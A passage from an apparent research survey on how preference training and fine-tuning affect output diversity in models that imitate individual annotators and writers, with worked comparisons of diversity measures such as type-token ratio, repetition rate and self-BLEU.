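Preference training sometimes increased diversity. DPO slightly raised semantic diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks in the Think line and on GSM8K in the Instruct line. The researchers suggest that DPO can partly correct a model that SFT has narrowed too much.

The GSM8K result is the most convincing. Semantic diversity rose from 0.105 to 0.141 among all answers, and by a similar amount among correct ones, from 0.098 to 0.137. Accuracy also rose, from 73% to 77%, so the model gave a wider variety of correct answers. RL then reduced diversity to 0.078. The increases in the Think line are weaker evidence. On its two mathematics tasks, diversity rose by 0.007 among all answers but by only 0.002 among correct ones, so most of the extra variety was in incorrect answers.

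These exceptions show that DPO can add variety in practice, as the theory of its optimum allows. But the cause may differ from the one in the theoretical example, where the other annotators overused the most common phrasing. Nothing in the study suggests that the rejected mathematics answers did the same.

### Length and sampling

Output length can change the verdict on whether a model has narrowed. Cheng and colleagues compared base models with their fully post-trained versions, so their results cannot separate SFT from DPO. They drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts and calculated both the average uncertainty per token and the total entropy of a whole output. For story writing, they found:

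| Model | Effective choices per token | Total entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 → 2.1 | 445 → 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 3.1 | 1,320 → 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.7 → 2.2 | 692 → 892 |

All three models became more predictable from one token to the next, but only Llama's total entropy fell. Qwen's hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by 29% because its stories grew from an average of about 330 tokens to about 1,120, as inferred from the published figures. A longer story has more points at which two versions can diverge, even if the model has fewer likely options at each one.

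Cheng and colleagues conclude that post-training reorganises uncertainty instead of simply removing it. But they also found that, at equal length and uncertainty per token, the post-trained models' outputs varied less in meaning. Their results therefore qualify the evidence of narrowing more than they overturn it. Length could matter even more for annotator models, because their explanations are only about a dozen words long and CAPO over-corrected length in some settings.

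Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain why sampling more randomly often fails to recover lost variety. In the 14 models they studied, valid and invalid next tokens were mixed far down the probability ranking. Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely tokens, but much of it goes to invalid ones, while a stricter cut-off removes valid tokens along with the invalid. The losses multiply over the length of an output. If a cut-off keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid outputs remain reachable (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12).

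In the Olmo 3 study, when the researchers stopped the final Think model from writing out its reasoning, diversity stayed low on most tasks. Diversity roughly doubled on two sets of summaries, from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 for news articles, but the judge's ratings of those summaries fell sharply. This kind of variety would not help an annotator model, which has to vary in the way the annotator does.

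### What carries over to a single annotator

If worked solutions by two models count as narrow data, so do a few hundred answers by one person. Those answers contain many examples of the annotator's favourite opening but very few of rarer habits, such as a qualification that appears twice in 280 answers, so the adapter has little to learn the rarer habits from. SFT is also the heavier of the two training stages and produces most of the gain in recognisability. SFT therefore plausibly narrows an annotator model more than CAPO does.

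The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. The Olmo 3 study measured diversity among outputs for the same input, while the main worry about annotator models is that they reuse one template across different items. Its SFT stages also used millions of examples, so its models had far more opportunity to move away from the base model than an adapter trained for fewer than a hundred updates.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Post-training studies measure how much diversity is lost relative to the base model, and by that standard a model of the terse annotator should lose a great deal. Imitation should instead be judged by whether the model is narrower than the annotator. SFT trains the model to reproduce the annotator's own proportions, and misses them mainly because data and training are limited. By contrast, the preference objective's ideal solution exaggerates whatever distinguishes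 the annotator from the others. SFT could therefore cause most of the narrowing relative to the base model, while CAPO causes most of the excess narrowing relative to the annotator.

Counting one habit at each stage would help show which stage amplifies it. Suppose an annotator begins 30 of 100 explanations with "The context mentions". If the SFT model does so 50 times and the CAPO model 55 times, SFT added 20 of the 25 extra uses. If the counts are 32 and 55, the preference stage added 23 of the 25. Because greedy decoding can inflate these counts on its own, the test would also need sampled outputs, which Chen and colleagues did not generate.

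## Evidence from models that imitate individual writers

Researchers have also used language models to imitate product reviewers, bloggers, novelists and survey respondents. If imitating one person tends to exaggerate that person's habits, these experiments should show it too. Most of them put samples of the person's work in a prompt, without training the model on them. The imitations were more often too generic than exaggerated, and the clearest case of excessive repetition involved a model that copied its examples.

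### Copying that passes for style

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) prompted six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. A simple prompt told the model to learn the writing style. A more complex one listed aspects of style to imitate and forbade copying sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

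The researchers compared the generated reviews with the examples using embeddings designed to tell authors apart. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. A generated review passed as the target author's if it was within 0.265 of the examples. The researchers also counted sentences that matched the examples exactly:

| Model | Passed as the author's | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, complex prompt |
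|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Gemini's lead therefore came largely from copying, which the explicit ban hardly reduced. Gemini also reused sentence structures. For example, one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

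The reviewers also repeated themselves. Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with the other three and found 58 identical sentences, even though every review covered a different kind of product. Each model comparison used two-thirds as much text, so the equivalent human figure is about 39. Gemini reused sentences nearly 20 times as often as the reviewers did. DeepSeek and Grok with the simple prompt were close to the human rate, while Claude and the two GPT models reused fewer than half as many sentences. Most of the models therefore repeated themselves less than a faithful imitation would.

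A model can copy from its examples without repeating itself if it copies a different sentence each time. Gupta and Ishihara counted shared sentences only between each generated review and its examples, but they also plotted the embeddings of all the reviews together. Despite the copying, Gemini's reviews were spread about as widely as the human ones. Grok's and DeepSeek's were closer together, which they interpret as more limited stylistic diversity. Copying and repetition are harder to separate in short explanations, where "Irrelevant." can be both a copy of a training answer and a repeat of an earlier output.

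Other style scores also reward copying. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, note that a system can inflate its style accuracy by sampling random sentences from the target's writing. They also tested how well different methods recognise style. GPT-4.1 picked the right author's text over another person's 80.7% of the time. But it was only 67.8% accurate when it had to tell apart model-written text produced with and without a sample of the author's writing, which was not reliably better than some simple measures of word overlap. Some of these errors may have occurred because the generating model didn't pick up the author's style.

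### Consistent writers are easier to imitate

Some reviewers were easier to imitate than others. Gupta and Ishihara tested three explanations: consistency (how similar a person's six reviews were to one another), distinctiveness (how far the person's average style was from the nearest other reviewers' styles), and topic similarity (how closely the generated review matched the examples in subject and vocabulary). They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

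Less consistent reviewers were harder to imitate. The correlation between the spread of a person's reviews and the distance of the imitations was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the GPT models. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. Distinctiveness did not predict success for any model, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.15. Topic similarity was correlated with closer imitation only for Gemini, and only on the two measures based on shared words. Copying would also raise scores on those measures.

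Part of the consistency result may be an artifact of the measurement. Both quantities come from the same embeddings, and any text tends to be farther, on average, from a scattered group of reviews than from a tight one. The researchers also chose the 100 most consistent reviewers out of 2,144, so the result may not apply to less consistent writers.

If it does carry over to annotators, people who rely on a few formulas should be among the easiest to imitate, whether or not their formulas are unusual. A high recognisability score would then partly reflect how consistent the annotator is.

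Distance scores also favour typical text, as averaged embeddings do. A reviewer's six reviews were 0.13 apart on average, but a text whose embedding matched the average of all six would be only about 0.06 from each.

### Imitations that are too generic

The reviewers wrote about 700 words at a time in a fairly uniform genre. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, covered a wider range, with 400 everyday authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write that text in the author's style. As a baseline, they gave four of the six models only the summary. Trained classifiers then judged whether the result and the original had the same author:

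| Input | News | Email | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and five samples | 95–97% | 96–97% | 50–66% | 17–21% |
| Summary only | 93–94% | 85–86% | 49–57% | 8–10% |

The ranges span the results for the different models. The high scores for news are weak evidence that the models imitated style, because they did almost as well without seeing any of the author's writing. The classifiers were probably responding mainly to the content. For blogs, writing samples roughly doubled the success rate, but it remained low.

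Wang and colleagues report that the outputs often reverted to an average, generic tone. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made imitation worse. For emails, a classifier included the true author in its top five guesses for 36% of outputs, down from 69%. The researchers suggest that samples on one topic contain too little of the author's range. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

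A model's own habits can make its imitations of a writer repetitive, even when they don't capture the writer's style. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's imitations of an author were consistent with one another but distinguishable from the author's real texts. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) cites findings that model-written text is less stylistically diverse than human creative writing.

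### Caricature in simulated people

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature by two conditions. The first is individuation, where the output differs from the model's default answer. The second is exaggeration, where the subject's defining traits crowd out a meaningful response to the topic. Recognisability scores measure something close to individuation, but they do not measure exaggeration.

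One study prompted GPT-4 to write as members of demographic groups, with 100 outputs for each combination of group and topic. It measured exaggeration by placing the outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 matches what an unspecified "person" writes about the topic, and a score of 1 matches what a member of the group writes when the prompt names no topic. When the topic was computers and electronics, simulated nonbinary people wrote about identity, while the unspecified person wrote about computers. Exaggeration was greater for broad topics such as health than for specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving.

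Annotator models might be less prone to this kind of caricature because annotation items are highly specific. But a 2023 model's stereotypes of groups are only loosely comparable to models of individual annotators. The scale also contains no text by real members of the groups, so it measures exaggeration relative to the model's own defaults. The annotators' own explanations allow a stricter comparison.

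Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, these "digital twins" had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based only on demographic details and 0.734 for the model with no personal information. The individual answers did help with ranking people relative to one another, raising the average correlation with the real answers to 0.20, from 0.15 using demographics alone.

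The twins' answers varied less from person to person than the humans' answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the demographic simulations than to those of the people the twins represented. The model therefore made individuals too similar and relied on traits of their groups, which is nearly the opposite of exaggerating what is distinctive about each person. The outcomes were mostly ratings and choices, so they do not measure repeated wording.

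### Word statistics and repetition loops

Instead of relying on a prompt, one can impose an author's word patterns while the model generates text. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, counted which tokens follow which in a source text and used the counts to adjust the scores of a small model, TinyLlama. No training of the model was involved. At each step, the score *z<sub>i</sub>* for a possible next token *i* becomes

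$$z_i' = z_i + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n \log P_n(i \mid \text{context}),$$

where *P<sub>n</sub>* is the token's estimated probability in the source text given the previous *n* − 1 tokens. The weights *w<sub>n</sub>* are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

Of the three sources, only *Don Quixote* has a single author. At λ = 0.1, style perplexity, a measure of how surprising the output is given the source's word patterns, improved by 24.7% for that book. No setting improved it for the other two sources, news headlines and research abstracts. At high settings, the text often became incoherent or fell into loops, as in one sample where a character said "You're welcome" over and over.

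A milder setting shows how repetition can improve a style score. At λ = 0.4, one sample kept returning to the feeling of rain on the narrator's skin. Its style perplexity was 393, compared with 784 for the unmodified model's sample from the same prompt, and the model's ordinary perplexity also fell, from 1.9 to 1.4. Lower is better on both measures, and repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict.

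The repetitive loops may come from disrupting a small model under greedy decoding rather than from too much of Cervantes's style. As published, the formula lowers the scores of continuations that Cervantes uses, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and the method leaves tokens that are absent from the tables unchanged. At λ = 1, a token that follows the previous two half the time loses about 0.42 from the three-token term alone, while one that never follows them loses nothing from that term. This would explain why the share of two-token sequences that also occur in *Don Quixote* fell from 0.478 to 0.141 as λ rose.

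Ahmed found that prompting worked better for *Don Quixote* and training a low-rank adapter worked better for headlines. Prompting did not prevent repetition either. Four sentences in the prompted sample began with "I had never seen", although its style perplexity was only 172.

### Training on one person's writing

Training can bring a model much closer to a writer's distinctive voice. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the complete works of individual authors. Readers with graduate training in creative writing often came to prefer the AI text after fine-tuning, which replaced the generic chatbot voice with the author's characteristic vocabulary. For example, a prompted imitation of Junot Díaz was full of clichés, while the fine-tuned model used his mixture of English and Spanish slang.

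This evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimisation, and a writer's complete works contain far more text than a few hundred short explanations. The readers' preferences also concern individual excerpts, so they do not show whether the model used the same slang in all of them.

Evidence on diversity from per-person preference optimisation is hard to find outside CAPO. *GRAVITY* (2025) compares SFT with DPO for writing book descriptions suited to particular users, but its listed measures are how often users prefer a description and how interesting they find it. It also aims to please users rather than write like them. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a compact representation of each user without preference pairs and reports accuracy, prediction error and word overlap with reference texts. None of these measures would directly show that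 a model repeats itself. The resources needed for per-user training may be one reason for the shortage of evidence. Jin and colleagues left such training out of one of the methods they compared because they considered it too resource-intensive at scale.

### Variety within and across people

Models that are each repetitive can still differ from one another, so personalisation could increase variety across people while reducing it within each person's outputs. Studies of writing assistance mostly address variety across people. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Different people's edited texts were more alike in style than the texts they wrote unaided, but less alike than the unedited AI drafts. The drafts were not personalised, so the result shows what happens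 when everyone starts from the same generic style.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses a mathematical model and a simulation to explore whether personalised assistants would prevent this convergence. The simulation has 100 invented writers, each represented by how often they use ten abstract features of language. At every step, each writer's style shifts towards a mixture of their preferred style and their assistant's style, and the assistant learns from what people write. A setting, ρ, determines whether the assistant learns from everyone equally (0) or only from its own user (1).

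After 200 steps, the average difference between writers was 0.057 at ρ = 0 and 0.171 at ρ = 1, on a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all writers are identical. These numbers illustrate the assumptions and do not predict how real writers would change. If every writer gives the assistant's style a weight of λ, the equations imply that the eventual difference between two writers is

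$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

times the difference between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.5, half of the difference survives at ρ = 0 and all of it at ρ = 1. The fraction never exceeds 1, so personalisation in this model can preserve differences but cannot exaggerate them. The model therefore rules out caricature by assumption.

Thejaswi and colleagues did not measure repetition within one person's writing, but a small example shows how the two kinds of variety are related. Suppose that one writer prefers phrasing A 80% of the time and phrasing B otherwise, and that another has the reverse preference. For two writers who contribute equally, the entropy of their combined output is the average entropy within each writer plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The first two rows below use the equation with λ = 0.5, and the last adds exaggeration. Entropy and divergence are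 in nats:

| Case | Use of A by each writer | Variety within writers | Variety across writers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 65% and 35% | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| ρ = 1 | 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Exaggerated habits | 95% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

From the first row to the second, the output imitating each writer becomes less varied, but only down to the level of that writer's own work. In the last row it is less varied than the writer's own work, while variety across writers is highest. The combined figure is the same in every row, so pooling the outputs of several annotators' models could hide a loss of variety within each one.

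Personalisation does not always increase diversity across people either. The digital twins received extensive information about each individual but still varied less from person to person than the real people did.

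## Four measures of repetition, worked on one set of explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest four checks on the diversity of CAPO's outputs: type-token ratio (TTR), unique-output ratio, repetition rate and self-BLEU. Different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders of repetitiveness, and so can a single measure under different ways of counting. This section uses two invented sets of six explanations, which are small enough for readers to check every count by hand.

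In set A, a model writes "Different topics" four times and "The same topic" twice. In set B, a model fills one sentence frame with twelve different nouns:

- Q1 asks about cost whereas Q2 asks about speed
- Q1 asks about safety whereas Q2 asks about comfort
- Q1 asks about diet whereas Q2 asks about exercise
- Q1 asks about visas whereas Q2 asks about flights
- Q1 asks about grammar whereas Q2 asks about spelling
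- Q1 asks about batteries whereas Q2 asks about screens

Set A resembles the explanations of the R2 annotator who writes "Different topics", and set B resembles those of the annotator who contrasts what "Q1 asks" with what "Q2 asks". The six explanations in each set are for six different items, so comparing them measures across-input diversity. If they were six attempts at one item, the same formulas would measure per-input diversity.

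| Measure | Set A | Set B | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR, averaged over outputs | 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 | higher |
| TTR, all outputs pooled | 5/14 = 0.36 | 17/54 = 0.31 | higher |
| Unique-output ratio | 2/6 = 0.33 | 6/6 = 1.00 | higher |
| Repetition rate, two-word sequences, pooled | 5/8 = 0.63 | 26/48 = 0.54 | lower |
| Two-word sequences that also occur in another output | 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 | lower |
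| Self-BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 1.00 | 0.70 | lower |

Most readers would probably call set A more repetitive. The measures in the last four rows give the same ranking, although the pooled repetition rate differs only slightly between the sets. But both versions of TTR rank set A as more diverse.

### Type-token ratio

TTR is the oldest of the four measures. Linguists and psychologists were using it by the 1940s to compare people's vocabularies:

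$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The level of diversity TTR captures depends on the text it is calculated on. Averaging the TTR of each output, as Chen and colleagues do, measures variety within one output. Neither explanation in set A repeats a word, so set A gets a perfect score even though it is the more repetitive set. The sentences in set B score lower because "asks" and "about" each occur twice, which leaves seven different words among nine.

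Pooled TTR joins all the outputs into one text before counting. Set A then has five different words among 14, a ratio of 0.36, and set B has 17 among 54, a ratio of 0.31. The measure responds to repetition across outputs but cannot separate it from repetition within them. It also tends to fall as a text grows, and set B scores lower because it has nearly four times as many words as set A. The first 14 words of set B include eight different ones, a ratio of 0.57.

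Distinct-*n* extends TTR from single words to sequences of *n* words, which researchers call *n*-grams:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

With *n* = 1, distinct-*n* is the same as TTR. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) credits the measure to a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, who used it to evaluate dialogue systems. Pooled distinct-2 is 3/8 (0.38) for set A and 22/48 (0.46) for set B. Counting pairs of words instead of single words therefore reverses the ranking.

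No version of TTR can measure how varied a model's answers to one input are without several sampled answers. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, trained language models for 20 passes over 2,000 short texts, until they predicted those texts almost perfectly. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average TTR of greedy continuations rose from 0.35 to 0.63 in the longer of two tests, as the model fell into fewer loops. But its next-token predictions became much more concentrated, with average entropy falling from 3.47 to 1.46. Repeated samples from the same opening would therefore probably have become more alike, even though TTR rose.

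### Unique-output ratio

The unique-output ratio compares whole outputs:

$$\text{unique-output ratio} = \frac{\text{number of different outputs}}{\text{total number of outputs}}$$

This measure is a count with no standard method of calculation, and a higher value means more diversity. When the outputs are for different items, it measures across-input diversity. It detects the repetition in set A that per-output TTR misses.

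Its main weakness is that changing one noun makes an output unique, so set B gets a perfect score for six copies of the same sentence frame. The measure can miss even more repetition in longer outputs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention a collection of GPT-4 stories, 59% of which begin with "Once upon a time". All of those stories could still count as different. Finding the shared frame requires measures of sentence structure or meaning.

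The ratio also ignores how often each output occurs. If a model writes only two explanations for 100 items, its ratio is 0.02 whether it uses each of them 50 times or one of them 99 times. The effective number of outputs distinguishes these cases. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of outputs with text *i*, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big).$$

The exponent is the entropy of the outputs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the same kind of quantity divided by the number of valid answers, but nobody knows that number for free-text explanations. Without that division, the formula gives 2.0 for the even split and 1.06 for the uneven one. Set A has 1.9 effective outputs and set B has 6.

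The unique-output ratio also depends on the number of outputs. Suppose a model writes "Different topics" with a probability of two thirds and "The same topic" otherwise. Its expected ratio is 0.72 for two outputs, 0.32 for six and 0.02 for 100, even though the model behaves the same way each time. A model's ratio over 100 test items is therefore not comparable with an annotator's ratio over 300 training items. The CAPO test sets avoid this problem because all four annotators answered all 100 items.

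### The several meanings of repetition rate

Chen and colleagues do not define repetition rate. Most definitions count repeated word sequences, and a lower value means more diversity. These definitions differ in where a sequence has to recur to count.

One version counts repetition inside a single output. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes it under the name seq-rep-*n*:

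$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences in the output}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences in the output}}$$

The repetition rate is one minus the output's distinct-*n*. Researchers use it to detect loops in long texts. Each sentence in set B has eight two-word sequences, and only "asks about" occurs twice, so the rate is 1/8. In set A, the rate is 0.

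A second version applies the same formula to the pooled outputs. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training data, measures the proportion of repeated four-word sequences in a collection. This could mean counting every occurrence of a repeated sequence or only those after the first. For two-word sequences in set A, the first method gives a rate of 8/8 and the second gives 5/8.

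A third version measures the share of each output's sequences that occur in at least one other output. All the two-word sequences in set A recur in this way. In set B, five of the eight sequences in each sentence come from the frame ("Q1 asks", "asks about" twice, "whereas Q2" and "Q2 asks"), and the other three contain a noun.

There is also a self-repetition score, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) includes in a comparison of diversity measures. For an output *d* with *k* four-word sequences, it is

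$$\text{SRS}(d) = \log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} N_i + 1\Big),$$

where *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of other outputs that contain sequence *i*. The final score is the average over all the outputs.

The definitions give very different results for the two sets:

| Definition | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Within each output, two words | 0 | 0.13 |
| Pooled, two words, after the first occurrence | 0.63 | 0.54 |
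| Found in another output, two words | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Pooled, four words, after the first occurrence | undefined | 0.14 |
| Self-repetition score, four words | 0 | 1.79 |

The last two rows show the danger of using long sequences to measure repetition in short explanations. Set A has no four-word sequences, so its pooled rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), yet its self-repetition score is 0, the best possible result. In set B, the only four-word sequence that recurs is "whereas Q2 asks about". Each output shares it with the other five, so the score is log 6, or 1.79.

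Two models can also have the same pooled rate when one repeats itself within outputs and the other across them. Suppose one model writes "not clear, not clear" and "no info, no info", and another writes "the context says nothing" and "the context says little". Each pair contains six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so the pooled rate is 1/3 for both models. The first model has a repetition rate of 1/3 within each output and no overlap between outputs, while the second never repeats a sequence within an output but shares two thirds of each output's sequences with the other.

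These faults have different causes and probably need different remedies. The first is the sort of looping that greedy decoding often produces in long texts. The second is what we would expect if an adapter had learned a stock opening. CAPO evaluations should therefore report both the repetition rate within each output and the share of each output's sequences that occur in other outputs. For explanations of about a dozen words, two-word sequences are a reasonable choice, because longer ones would exclude many of the terse annotator's answers.

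### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a 2002 measure for comparing machine translations with human ones. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring each generated sentence against all the others and averaging the results to detect mode collapse.

BLEU starts with *p<sub>n</sub>*, the share of an output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference texts. If a sequence occurs several times in the output, it counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of these shares for sequences of one to *N* words:

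$$\text{BLEU}_N = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\Big)$$

BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference closest to it in length. For a set of *M* outputs *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>M</sub>*, self-BLEU is

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{BLEU}\big(y_m;\ \{y_k\}_{k\neq m}\big).$$

A higher self-BLEU means less diversity. Some papers reverse the scale. Sumita and colleagues, for example, report one minus self-BLEU. They calculate it over ten outputs for the same input, so their figures measure per-input diversity. Applying the formula to one output per input measures across-input diversity.

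Each sentence in set B shares seven of its nine words with the other sentences, five of its eight two-word sequences, three of its seven three-word sequences and one of its six four-word sequences. The sentences are all the same length, so there is no brevity penalty. With *N* = 2, self-BLEU is √(7/9 × 5/8), or 0.70. With *N* = 4, the usual setting for BLEU, it is the fourth root of 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7 × 1/6, or 0.43.

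Set A has a self-BLEU of 1 with *N* = 2, because every output has an exact copy elsewhere in the set. With *N* = 4, the formula breaks down. "Different topics" contains no sequences of three or four words, and "The same topic" contains none of four, so some of the shares are zero divided by zero. The result depends on how the software handles this:

| Rule for the counts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
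| Treat a missing share as 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Replace a share of 0, or a missing one, with 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Leave out sequence lengths that the output is too short to contain | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Add 1 to both counts for sequences of two or more words | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Under the first two rules, set A appears more diverse than set B. The second and fourth rules are forms of smoothing, which prevents one zero from reducing the whole score to zero. Using *N* = 2 avoids this problem for both sets, though not for a one-word answer such as "Irrelevant." A self-BLEU score for short explanations means little unless the researchers state their smoothing rule and *N*.

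#### Sequence length and faulty code

The choice of *N* also matters for longer texts. Zhu and colleagues tested older text generators on image captions. For one model, self-BLEU was 0.916 with *N* = 2 and 0.408 with *N* = 5. Among the other models, LeakGAN had higher overlap than TextGAN with *N* = 2, 4 and 5, but lower overlap with *N* = 3.

Published scores may also contain errors. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official self-BLEU code updated the outputs at each evaluation but kept the references from the first one, so it compared a model's new outputs with its old ones. When the researchers took both from the same set, every model scored exactly 1, probably because the corrected code compared each output with a set that still included it. They replaced self-BLEU with a different measure.

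When a program excludes an output from its own references, it must remove only one copy and leave any duplicates in place. If it deletes every identical text, or removes duplicates before it starts, set A shrinks to "Different topics" and "The same topic". These two explanations share no words, because "topics" and "topic" count as different words, so self-BLEU falls from 1 to 0 even though set A is the most repetitive set.

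The brevity penalty can also hide copying. Suppose a model writes "Q2 asks about speed" and every other output is a nine-word sentence, one of which contains those four words in order. All of the model's word sequences match, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.29. The researchers who found the fault in the code computed their own BLEU scores without the penalty. Annotator models can produce both one-word and full-sentence answers, so evaluators should state whether they apply the penalty.

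Some papers use "self-BLEU" for a different quantity. Carlsson and colleagues use it for the highest BLEU score between an output and any single other output, and report the average and maximum of these scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Before the extra training, the small model TinyLlama had an average of 1.5 and a maximum of 96.8. The maximum shows that at least two of its texts were nearly identical, which the average alone would not show.

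#### How the number of outputs affects self-BLEU

Adding outputs gives each output more references to match, which can only raise the shares *p<sub>n</sub>*. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original proposal does not make clear how many sentences it used. The 2019 paper computes its own scores by comparing each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999.

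One remedy is to average self-BLEU over many subsets of a fixed size *k*. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}(V) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\text{Self-BLEU}(W)\big]$$

Here *V* is the full set of outputs and *W* is a random subset of *k* of them. This makes sets of different sizes comparable, but the choice of *k* still affects the result. The next table uses sequences of up to two words:

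| Outputs in each subset | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

When outputs are compared in pairs, set A looks more diverse, because eight of its 15 pairs combine "Different topics" with "The same topic" and have no overlap. When three or more outputs are compared, it looks less diverse. Set B's score stays the same because any two of its sentences share the same frame. Small subsets therefore make a model that alternates between a few fixed answers look more varied than it is. Comparing all 100 test outputs avoids this and takes little computation.

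Even when calculated correctly, self-BLEU may be too insensitive for some tasks. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calculated it for six models' summaries of 500 news articles and found values between 0 and 0.047. Summaries of different stories share few long sequences, so the models' scores could not differ much. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work in which self-BLEU failed to detect mode collapse. For short, formulaic explanations, the score can instead be close to 1 for both a model and the annotator it imitates.

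### Correcting for length

Because CAPO can change the length of explanations, diversity scores need a correction for length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared whole news articles, averaging 452 words, with their first three sentences, averaging 76 words. Without a length correction, the sum of distinct-1, distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 was higher for the openings (3.04) than for the whole articles (2.64).

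One correction, moving-window TTR, averages the TTR of every run of *w* consecutive words. HD-D uses random samples of a fixed number of words instead. Both corrections removed most of the difference between the articles and their openings. Moving-window TTR was 0.84 for the articles and 0.86 for the openings, and HD-D was 0.90 and 0.89.

A third method, the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), calculates the average number of words it takes for a text's TTR to drop to a threshold, usually 0.72. A higher MTLD means more diversity. A single explanation of a dozen words often ends before its TTR drops that far, so MTLD is only practical for pooled explanations.

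Applied to the pooled sets, the corrections reverse the original ranking:

| Words counted | TTR, set A | TTR, set B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| First 14 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Moving window of 14 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Moving window of 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Set B gets an almost perfect score with the five-word window because the words of its frame recur only every nine words. Windows shorter than a typical explanation therefore measure mainly repetition within outputs. Scores from windows on pooled text also depend on the order of the outputs. For the last row, all the copies of "Different topics" come first, and mixing them with the others would change the score. Researchers should put every model's outputs in the same item order, or average over many random orders.

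A fixed window also shows when repetition really increases with length. Carlsson and colleagues measured TTR over the last 96 tokens in continuations of 96 and 224 tokens. Human texts scored 0.735 at the shorter length and 0.738 at the longer. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama dropped from 0.485 to 0.345, so its text became more repetitive as it went on.

#### Cutting outputs to the same length

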